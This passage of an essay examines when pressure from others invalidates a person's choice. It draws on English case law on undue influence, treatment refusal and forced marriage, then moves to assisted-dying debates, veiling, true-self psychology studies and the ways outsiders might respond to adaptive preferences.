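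In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, judges presume that one person has influence over the other, and nobody may dispute it. They don't presume this between husband and wife, because a wife may well give her husband large benefits out of affection. Lord Nicholls also thought that a wife's ordinary guarantee of her husband's debts needs no special explanation, since a wife whose family lives off his business has her own reasons to support it. That is true of many marriages, but a wife with no other income may have little choice, and on this reasoning her dependence is mainly a motive for signing.

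The bank usually doesn't know what the couple said to each other at home, but the Lords decided that it must take precautions whenever one partner guarantees the other's debts. In practice it asks a solicitor to confirm that he has advised the wife. He should see her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. He can advise her not to sign but can't block the guarantee, although he should stop acting for her if somebody is obviously doing her a grievous wrong. He may also be her husband's solicitor, because hiring a separate one would cost more.

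Independent advice therefore mainly ensures that the wife understands the risk. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under undue influence. He refused to make banks or solicitors find out whether a wife was under such influence, because the questions would outrage many wives and solicitors could not do the job "in any really worthwhile way". A solicitor would greatly help a woman like D, who had the facts wrong, but would do less for a woman like A, who knows the facts and has to go home to her husband. The wives' lawyers called the existing system a charade. Lord Nicholls admitted that only a ban on such guarantees could rule out abuse completely, but Mrs Etridge lost her appeal.

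The precautions a bank must take also depend on the form of the loan. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court restated the rule that a bank need not take them when it appears to be lending to a couple jointly. A wife whose husband bullies her into signing as a joint borrower may therefore get less protection than if he had bullied her into signing a guarantee, unless the bank knows the money is for him.

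### A patient who refused blood

In July 1992 a woman of twenty, whom the courts called T, was in hospital with pneumonia after a car accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant, in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, a member of a faith that rejects blood transfusions. T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, T told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a transfusion. That night she was alone with her mother again in an ambulance, and soon afterwards repeated the refusal and signed a form that nobody had explained to her.

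T had asked whether the doctors could use something other than blood, such as sugar solutions. A doctor told her that there were other fluids, though they carried oxygen less well, and that she would probably not need blood. The baby was stillborn, and T was soon on a ventilator. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, and the judge allowed a transfusion. He found that T had been capable of deciding and that her mother's influence had not been undue, but that her refusal had not covered an emergency in which she might die without blood.

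Three Court of Appeal judges upheld the result in *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992). Lord Donaldson began from the principle that a capable adult may refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason, even if she will die. But doctors must make sure that the decision is hers. The refusal stands if her family persuades her, however strongly they argue, but not if she is "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. He told doctors to consider how tired, ill or depressed the patient is, and who has been talking to her, since a parent or spouse may be harder to resist, particularly on religious matters.

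Lord Donaldson and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss both thought there was plenty of evidence that T's mother had overborne her will. T could not say what her mother had told her, and her mother chose not to testify, so the judges relied on circumstantial evidence: the timing of the two refusals, the state T was in and her mother's convictions. That seems enough to justify serious doubt, which Lord Donaldson held should be resolved in favour of preserving life. But the evidence does not rule out that T, frightened and with her mother beside her, went back to something she had half believed since childhood.

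The third judge, Lord Justice Staughton, thought it misleading to ask whether a patient acted of her own free will, because nearly every decision is voluntary in some sense and every decision is subject to influences, including the surgeon's advice. In his view, a refusal is invalid only if outside influence has moved the patient away from what she herself wanted, and by more than the law allows. He had to decide the case even though he could suggest no more precise test. Philosophers have the same difficulty with Dworkin's "alien" influences and Enoch's "appropriate way".

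A critic quoted in The Independent that week complained that doctors now had to investigate patients as well as care for them. In practice, they have much more reason to investigate a refusal than an agreement. If T's mother had bullied her into accepting blood, her consent would have been just as doubtful, but a surgeon could probably have justified the treatment as an emergency. Pressure to accept what doctors recommend may therefore go unexamined.

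### Marrying to please one's parents

English judges used to annul a marriage for duress only if fear of immediate danger to "life, limb or liberty" had forced someone into it. In *Singh v Singh* (1971, vLex), a young woman had married to obey her parents, and the court refused to annul the marriage because she had faced no such danger. It quoted an earlier judge's view that marrying to escape "penury or social degradation" was not enough.

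The Court of Appeal changed this in *Hirani v Hirani* (1983). Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* explains that a Hindu couple arranged for their nineteen-year-old daughter to marry a Hindu she had never met, to end her relationship with a Muslim man. She lived with her parents and depended on their money. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Annotated Bibliography on Comparative and International Law relating to Forced Marriage*, they threatened to turn her out if she refused. She married him, never slept with him and left after six weeks. The court annulled the marriage, holding that the crucial question was whether the pressure had overborne her will and destroyed the reality of her consent.

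Whether her parents coerced her is debatable, since many people would say that parents don't owe an adult daughter a home. The judges didn't have to settle that because they looked at what the threat did to her. Later courts have done the same. 4PB's case note on *NS v MI* (2006) describes the test as subjective, so a timid daughter doesn't have to show that a braver one would have given in. The pressure also doesn't have to come from the person she marries.

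The word "overborne" is still rather misleading, because the daughter may have thought clearly throughout, compared a bad marriage with having nowhere to live, and chosen the marriage. In that case her will was working as well as A's was when she turned down the clinic. The problem was the choice her parents had given her, and a judge has to decide which choices parents may impose. According to the Department of Justice Canada, Scottish judges have held that reluctant or even resentful consent can still be consent. A court might rule either way on a daughter who marries because her mother would otherwise be heartbroken.

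She also has to prove the pressure on the balance of probabilities, often against her whole family. In a case made available by Dawson Cornwell (2011), a firm of family solicitors, the man relied on an English statement by the woman's mother, who spoke no English. A solicitor had prepared it with the woman's father translating. The judge disregarded the statement because nobody could tell whether it contained the mother's views or the father's, and found that the woman had not validly consented.

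### Adults who can decide but are not free to

An annulment comes after the wedding, but English courts can sometimes act earlier, even for adults with full capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) summarises a case about a man who lived with his elderly parents. The local authority alleged that he was physically and verbally aggressive, controlled who could visit them, tried to make his father sign over the house, and pressed both parents to agree to his mother moving into a care home against her wishes. He disputed most of this, so the judges ruled on the law as if the allegations were true.

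Because the parents had capacity, their son argued that the Mental Capacity Act left the courts no power to intervene. The Court of Appeal disagreed. *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012), on the UK Human Rights Blog, reports the ruling that the High Court can still protect capable adults from coercion and undue influence under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that comes from the court's own history rather than an Act of Parliament.

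Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) sets out the usual description of who qualifies, which comes from a 2005 judgment by Mr Justice Munby. The description covers vulnerable adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or "for some other reason" unable to make a free choice or give genuine consent. A court needs only reasonable grounds to believe that someone fits this description.

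The power is best used against the person applying the pressure. If a judge orders the son to stop shouting and let the nurses in, his parents can still decide where to live, whereas moving them out for their own safety would replace the son's decision with the court's. Lawyers still disagree about how far the power extends, and the words "for some other reason" are broad enough to worry people who want to live with difficult relatives without a court interfering.

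### Assisted dying and the fear of being a burden

The parents in *DL* could say who was pressing them. But a dying patient may feel she ought to stop using up her family's money and disrupting their sleep, although nobody has suggested it. She might feel this way because her son sighs when he changes her sheets, because the council pays for too few carers, or because she has always hated depending on anyone.

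Oregon has allowed assisted dying since 1997. According to the state's report for 2023, about 43 per cent of the people who died under the law had been concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers, and about 92 per cent about losing autonomy. Opponents of assisted dying often cite the 43 per cent figure as evidence of pressure.

The 43 per cent figure shows that the concern is common, but it doesn't measure coercion. It comes from a form the doctor fills in after the death, marking which of several concerns contributed to the request. A patient can have most of them at once, so the form doesn't show whether she would have asked for the drugs without this one. It also doesn't show whether anyone encouraged the concern. A woman whose children reassured her every day and one whose children complained every day would both be counted. The figure would also miss a patient whose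 son had threatened her if she told the doctor only about her loss of dignity.

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have allowed assisted dying in England and Wales for adults with capacity who were expected to die within six months. The person would have needed a "clear, settled and informed wish" to end their own life, and to have decided voluntarily, without coercion or pressure (Nugent, 2026, *UK End of Life Bill*). Two doctors would have assessed each request at least seven days apart, followed by a review panel and, normally, a period of reflection. In the version that the House of Commons passed in 2025, the clause referred to pressure "by any other person". A patient's own sense of being a burden therefore could not disqualify a request, although a son's hints could.

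That version ran out of time in the House of Lords after some members tabled hundreds of amendments, which led to accusations of a filibuster (Macdonald, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, 2026). Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, reintroduced the bill in June 2026, but the Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*, 2026). The Commons had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before. Another MP could try again, but would have to start from the beginning.

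Opponents of the assisted dying bill warned that vulnerable people might be coerced, and the case law gives them some support. In *Etridge*, the Lords doubted that a solicitor could discover whether a husband had pressed his wife to sign a guarantee. A doctor who meets a patient a few times is not obviously better placed, and a patient who depends on her son for meals has good reason not to say that he is pressuring her. Wives who lose their homes can at least go to court afterwards, but evidence of pressure that emerges after an assisted death comes too late to help the patient.

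Supporters can answer that doctors already face this problem. A patient may refuse a ventilator or a transfusion because she feels like a burden, and her doctors must respect that if she has capacity and nobody has overborne her will. Other people plan to end their own lives without any safeguards, such as a panel to check whether anyone has pressured them. Nugent's wife, who had cancer, prepared to take her own life if she needed to. He writes that her quality of life soared once she had the means, though she died naturally. The doctors and the panel under the bill would also have had weeks and several conversations, whereas T's doctors had one evening.

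Supporters and opponents may both be right about how well assessors detect pressure. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and relatives have pressured 50 of them. If the assessors detect 60 per cent of the pressured applicants and wrongly suspect 4 per cent of the others, they turn away 30 people who were pressured and 38 who were not. They approve the other 932, including 20 who were pressured. Supporters can point out that about 98 per cent of those approved were not pressured, while opponents can point to the 20 who were. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very hard to find because successful pressure may leave no record.

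I think the opponents' better argument is that legalising assisted dying can itself put pressure on patients, however well doctors detect pressure from other people. While it is illegal, a patient does not have to justify staying alive. Once it is available, she may start to feel that she is choosing to be looked after, even if her family would be horrified to hear it. But keeping it illegal also puts pressure on people with a settled wish to die, who must go on living, travel abroad or break the law.

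### Pressure from one person and pressure from everyone

The legal tests resemble several of the philosophical ones. Mental capacity is similar to the competency conditions for autonomy, and Lord Donaldson's question about whether the patient means what she says is close to Watson's question about whether she values what she does. In undue influence cases, judges ask how the person's intention was produced, as Christman and Enoch do. They also ask whether the person who influenced her behaved improperly. A court can therefore set aside a guarantee that Hill's deferential wife signed because she always does what her husband wants, if he put his own interests first while she trusted him to look after hers. It can do this however sincerely she approved of deferring to him.

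Judges are also sensible about foolish choices. They don't invalidate a decision just because it is foolish, but they treat a surprising decision as a reason to look more closely. Giving away a flat, for example, calls for an explanation, which may be that the giver loves the recipient.

Most of these tests require a particular person to have applied the pressure. Suppose nobody had threatened the daughter in *Hirani*, but she had grown up sure that an unmarried woman was a disgrace and had accepted the first man her parents suggested. She would have very little evidence of pressure to show a judge, and an English court would almost certainly call the marriage valid. On Enoch's account, her consent might still have a serious autonomy deficit if an unjust society had taught her that belief. The same problem arises with the patient who feels like a burden because the council provides too few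 carers. The words "for some other reason" in Munby's description might seem to include her, but a judge could not easily order a whole society to stop pressuring her.

There are good reasons for this limit. If general social pressure voided consent, most marriages in Ruth's town might be void, and wives who had never asked for help would lose the rights that come with marriage. Banks would stop lending to women whose upbringing looked too traditional. A judge can set aside a signature or restrain a bullying son, but it is mostly up to governments to provide more carers or stop employers from turning wives away. A valid marriage in Ruth's town is therefore no evidence that the town treats wives fairly.

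## Who may say that another person's choice is not their own?

A judge who annuls a marriage has to hear evidence and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Ruth's friend, a newspaper columnist or an aid agency can decide that a woman's choice is not really hers without any of these safeguards. If they are wrong, she suffers for it, because people stop taking her word about her own life.

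Rosen asks what entitles critics to think they know better than a person what she ought to believe. Sometimes a critic has a good answer. For example, anyone who had seen the clinic's rota knew better than D when the shift ended. But a critic who says that Ruth is wrong about what she wants is claiming to know something that can't be learned from a rota.

### When denial counts as a symptom

Suppose the friend tells Ruth that she wants to stay at home only because her relatives trained her to want it. If Ruth agrees, that seems to confirm the claim, but if she objects, the friend can reply that a woman trained this way would object.

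Ruth's denial does little to show whether pressure shaped her preference, because a woman who had absorbed her relatives' views would probably deny it, and so would a woman like B, who has always liked being at home. If the friend counts a denial as evidence of pressure, she must also count an admission as evidence against it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that pressure shaped Ruth's preference, and an 80 per cent chance that Ruth will deny it. If a denial would raise her estimate to 55 per cent, an admission would have to lower it to 30 per cent, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average 50. Hardly any critic would take an admission as evidence against the charge, but a friend who would feel confirmed by either answer learns nothing by asking.

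The friend can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would change her mind. She might accept Ruth's answer if Ruth gives it when her mother-in-law is away, knows what the job involves and has at some point seriously imagined doing it. If Ruth meets all these conditions and the friend is still unconvinced, the friend's theory is probably the problem.

The charge can also silence people who have something to report. Suppose a charity asks the town's wives what would help them, and they ask for a bus to the clinic. If the charity has decided that their wishes are symptoms of false consciousness, it may give them a course in self-esteem instead. Barnes made a similar complaint about people who dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. The relatives can make the same charge. If Ruth ever asks for the job, her mother-in-law can say the friend has put ideas into her head.

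### Rescue and the veil

Governments have used the charge too. American politicians presented the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan partly as a rescue of Afghan women. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod (2002), in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, compared this with Lord Cromer's rule of Egypt for Britain. Cromer condemned the veil as a sign of Egyptian women's oppression, but he did little for girls' education and opposed votes for women in England.

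Cromer's record is a reason to distrust rulers who claim to care about women in countries they want to control, but it doesn't show that the women had no grievances. Abu-Lughod doesn't defend the Taliban. She points out that the burqa was one regional style of covering before the Taliban forced it on all women, and that it let women go out among men they didn't know while observing seclusion. Western commentators were surprised when many women kept wearing it after the Taliban fell. Abu-Lughod replied that nobody expects people to wear shorts to the opera just because they are free to.

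The comparison explains why the women did not all change their clothes at once, but it makes the pressure sound milder than it sometimes is. The Taliban beat women who went without the burqa, whereas an opera-goer in shorts only gets stares. One woman could have worn the same burqa out of fear in 2000 and out of habit, faith or regard for her neighbours in 2002. An observer therefore can't tell from the burqa what she wants, and the veiled women Narayan describes had mixed feelings.

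Abu-Lughod asks what rescuers are saving women *to*, as well as what they are saving them from. In an interview for The Cairo Review's *Saving Muslim Women*, she said that government neglect hinders poor women in rural Egypt more than the veil does. She wants outsiders to take responsibility for the forms of global injustice that shape these women's lives, rather than leave other cultures alone.

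Saba Mahmood, another anthropologist, questioned the assumption that women who submit to religious norms must secretly want to be free of them. For *Politics of Piety* (2005), she studied women in Cairo who met in mosques to learn scripture and teach each other to live by it. One of them had thought it hypocritical to act shy when she did not feel shy, but she came to believe that God required shyness and that she could create the feeling by practising it. Many of the women saw the veil in the same way, as a means of becoming modest as well as a sign of modesty. Mahmood compared them to a pianist who submits to years of drill to play well.

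Some of these women were resisting pressure by being pious. One of them, Abir, kept going to religious classes although her husband mocked her for it and threatened to take a second wife. An observer who assumed that women are pious because of pressure, and that only rebellion is their own choice, would have misunderstood her marriage, in which the pressure was to be less devout.

Mahmood argues persuasively that people can exercise agency by living up to a norm as well as by breaking it. But exercising agency does not make a choice autonomous, and she did not set out to show that it does. The wife who taught herself to be content because her husband beat her for looking unhappy also exercised agency. To judge the Cairo women's choices, it would help to know what would have happened to one of them if she had lost her faith and said so.

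### Observers see their own values in other people

Psychologists have studied how people decide what someone else really wants. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think everyone has a good "true self" deep down, and judge what counts as good by their own moral views. Their first two studies had only 130 and 201 participants, but Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated them online with 803 Americans.

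Participants read about strangers whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as switching to a Mac. They then said whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self", meaning things learned from society or others. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the four neutral ones. When a police officer changed for the better, 79 per cent attributed the change to the officer's true self, but only about half did when one changed for the worse. There were exceptions to this pattern; for example, 59 per cent saw a boss's true self in a change for the worse, and 44 per cent in a change for the better.

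The second study used changes that liberals or conservatives would be expected to favour. Some characters had become religious or patriotic, while others had given up sexist views or started to care about the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each character's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Average rating of conservative changes | Average rating of liberal changes |
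|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 4.89 | 6.11 |
| 218 conservatives | 6.63 | 5.57 |

Both groups read the same descriptions, so the difference must come from the participants. But their values did not fully determine their ratings. Conservatives still rated the liberal changes above the middle of the scale, perhaps because these included a greedy person becoming generous, which most conservatives also like. Lee and Feldman found a much larger political difference than the original study. They also found that participants were slightly more likely to see a true self in changes that fitted social norms. If the same is true in Ruth's town, where staying at home is normal, her neighbours may be a little too ready to believe that she really wants to.

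People seem to judge what someone truly prefers partly by whether the act is good or bad, without noticing that they do so. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments in which 3,399 American adults were asked about people torn between gut feeling and careful thought. In the first, participants rated how much someone truly preferred to do something, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference. The average was 3.98 for neutral acts, such as buying a sandwich, but 2.63 for bad ones, such as stealing it. When the gut favoured the bad act, 51 per cent said the true preference lay in the head and 15 per cent said the gut. When the head favoured the bad act, 46 per cent said the gut and 15 per cent said the head.

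Yet when researchers asked about 200 other people what generally reveals a true preference in moral decisions, only about 6 per cent chose "whatever most people would agree is good or right", according to the *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*. Most chose gut instinct or careful thought. Participants in the first experiment were even less willing to say that they themselves truly preferred the bad act than that others did, so their judgements of others were not just condescension.

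The participants may often have been right. Most people care about being decent, so it is reasonable to guess that a thief has doubts. But when observers disagree about what is decent, as Ruth's friend and mother-in-law do, each will tend to think that Ruth agrees with her deep down. Asking what Ruth values, as Watson's test requires, does not avoid this problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that observers' moral views also affect what they think a person values and whether they think she is happy.

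The friend can check her judgment by reversing the case. She can imagine a woman in the city whose sisters-in-law look down on housewives, and who takes a job and says she loves it. If the friend would believe this woman without question, she needs a reason to doubt Ruth that does not depend on preferring careers. She could also ask someone who admires housewives to consider the same facts. Participants in the experiments read short descriptions of strangers, while the friend has known Ruth for years, so she has more evidence than they did but also a greater personal stake in being right.

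### Whose fault is it?

Khader and Enoch both think that critics can avoid insulting the people they describe. Khader, who defines adaptive preferences by their conflict with well-being, presumes that people generally want to flourish. If a woman goes hungry so that her husband can overeat, an aid worker should first look for what stops her from eating and ask for her help in finding it.

Enoch places the fault in the woman's situation and treats her agency and moral responsibility as a separate matter. Someone might knowingly join a cult, for example, and be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life. He also distinguishes believing that a preference is not autonomous from saying so publicly. If saying so would do great harm, that is a reason to keep quiet but not a reason to think it false.

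This is a good defence of philosophers, who can write about an unnamed woman without hurting her. It helps Ruth's friend less, because the friend has to speak to a real person. Ruth may be insulted to hear that her wishes are not her own, even if the friend adds that it isn't her fault. The friend would do better to talk about the relatives and say, "They have made it very hard for you to say yes." This rightly blames the relatives, and Ruth is in a good position to say whether it is true.

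### Three questions about one choice

People arguing about false consciousness often confuse three questions: whether a choice expresses the person's values, whether it is good for her, and whether others may interfere. A woman who has thought carefully about smoking and loves it may express her values when she smokes, but smoking is still bad for her, and her neighbours still may not take her cigarettes away. A daughter who became a dentist only to please her father may be thriving in a career she never valued.

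E's family beat her for wanting a job, and she now sincerely wants only a home. This preference is not fully her own, though she might be fairly happy. It would be wrong to force her to go to the clinic, but somebody should have stopped her family from beating her.

Enoch thinks that whether a choice is a person's own affects whether others may interfere with it. One reason not to interfere with people is to let them live by their own commitments. He argues that this reason weakens, and may disappear, if a woman has a commitment only because her oppressors gave it to her. He supports this by comparing interference with help. We have some reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project because it is his, but less reason if he wants it only because other people wronged him.

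Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and limits it. Losing one reason against interfering does not create a reason to interfere. Interventions tend to be expensive and to succeed only partly. It is also hard to know how much an injustice shaped a preference, or whether the woman is just making the best of bad options. Because a state cannot reliably tell which choices are autonomous, it might protect everyone's choices, including some that are not.

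Sovereignty gives a further reason to respect such choices. When a woman in Mill's Mormon settlement agrees to become a third wife, her decision may not reflect commitments that are fully her own. But if officials ignore her decision, they also take away her final say, which reduces her sovereignty without making her commitments any more her own. Enoch does not settle how much sovereignty should weigh against other considerations, though he thinks it especially important in politics.

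A person is sovereign only over matters that concern themselves. A mother who wants genital cutting for her daughter may be sincere, but the body is her daughter's, so the state can protect the girl without deciding whether the mother's preference is authentic.

### Taking away the best of bad options

France banned headscarves in schools in 2004 and face veils in public spaces in 2011 (Allegra Lab, *Lila Abu-Lughod on Colonial Feminism and Muslim Women*, 2014). Suppose a woman would most like to go out with her face uncovered and keep her family's goodwill, which would be worth 10 to her, but her family will not allow it. Going out in a face veil is worth 6 to her, staying indoors 3, and going out uncovered while her family shuns her 1, so she wears the veil. If the state bans it and her family does not relent, she stays indoors, which is worth 3 to her instead of 6.

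After her family took away the option she wanted, the state took away the one she settled for. Enoch thinks a person in her position is entitled at least to keep her best remaining option. He also sees some value in her choosing it herself rather than ending up with it, because even the bad parts of a life are part of its story.

A defender of the ban could answer that it changes what families can demand. If no woman may cover her face in the street, her relatives can hardly blame her for obeying the law, and they may let her go out uncovered with their blessing. She would then rise from 6 to 10. On these figures, the ban improves her prospects if her family is more than 43 per cent likely to relent. Enoch allows that fighting an oppressive system may sometimes require removing some people's best option. But the defender would need evidence about how families respond. And a woman like Abir,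 who covers herself out of conviction, loses something she wanted, whatever her family does.

### What each response takes for granted

People who think that pressure has shaped a choice can respond in ways that presume very different amounts about what the person wants.

| Response | What it presumes about her | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the penalties | almost nothing | she carries on as before |
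| Add options | she might want one of them | she ignores them |
| Ask in private | she may be holding something back | she repeats what she said |
| Give information | she may not know a relevant fact | she hears what she already knew |
| Raise consciousness | pressure may have shaped her beliefs or values | she may lose peace of mind, or friends |
| Prohibit the choice | she does not want it, or her wanting it should not count | she loses what she wanted |

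Lowering the penalties would let A take the job and B stay at home, without anyone having to work out which of them Ruth resembles. But anyone who lowers them presumes that the relatives have no right to impose them. The law can punish a husband for threatening his wife, but it can't order a sister-in-law to visit. Someone could still tell the relatives how many of their neighbours privately approve of wives working, which is roughly what the researchers in Riyadh did with husbands.

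Adding options presumes a little more and costs money. Enoch thinks a state may have a general duty to provide them. On this view, the state has already failed a woman who is deciding whether to go hungry for her husband.

Asking people questions in private and giving them information take little effort, but both can do harm. In Lusaka, the private vouchers seem to have left some women less happy. Information can also be used to push someone toward a choice. A clinic can inform Ruth by showing her the rota, but if it introduces her only to wives who love working, it is recruiting her.

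Consciousness-raising means getting people to examine how their society has shaped what they believe and want. An organiser who has already decided what participants should conclude presumes much more about them than one who lets them set the questions and leave with their opinions unchanged. The Cairo mosque lessons also taught women to re-examine their habits and desires, so a secular critic who distrusts those lessons should ask whether her own workshop gives people any more freedom to disagree.

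Consciousness-raising can also hurt people by correcting their false beliefs, as Kogelmann warns. Suppose that 800 of a district's 1,000 women believe that wives belong at home, and that the rule about wives will survive as long as at least 600 of them do. Critics persuade 50 women to change their minds. The rule survives, and those 50 now have to live under it without the belief that made it bearable. If the critics persuade another 200, the rule collapses and the first 50 are better off than when they held the belief. If the campaign stalls at 150 converts, all 150 are worse off than before.

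Kogelmann allows that some people may take pride in having seen through a false belief, and that this pride could outweigh the pain of doing so. But critics are still risking other people's contentment, often without facing the consequences themselves. Someone who persuades Ruth that her relatives have treated her unjustly should at least be prepared to keep her company if she becomes estranged from them.
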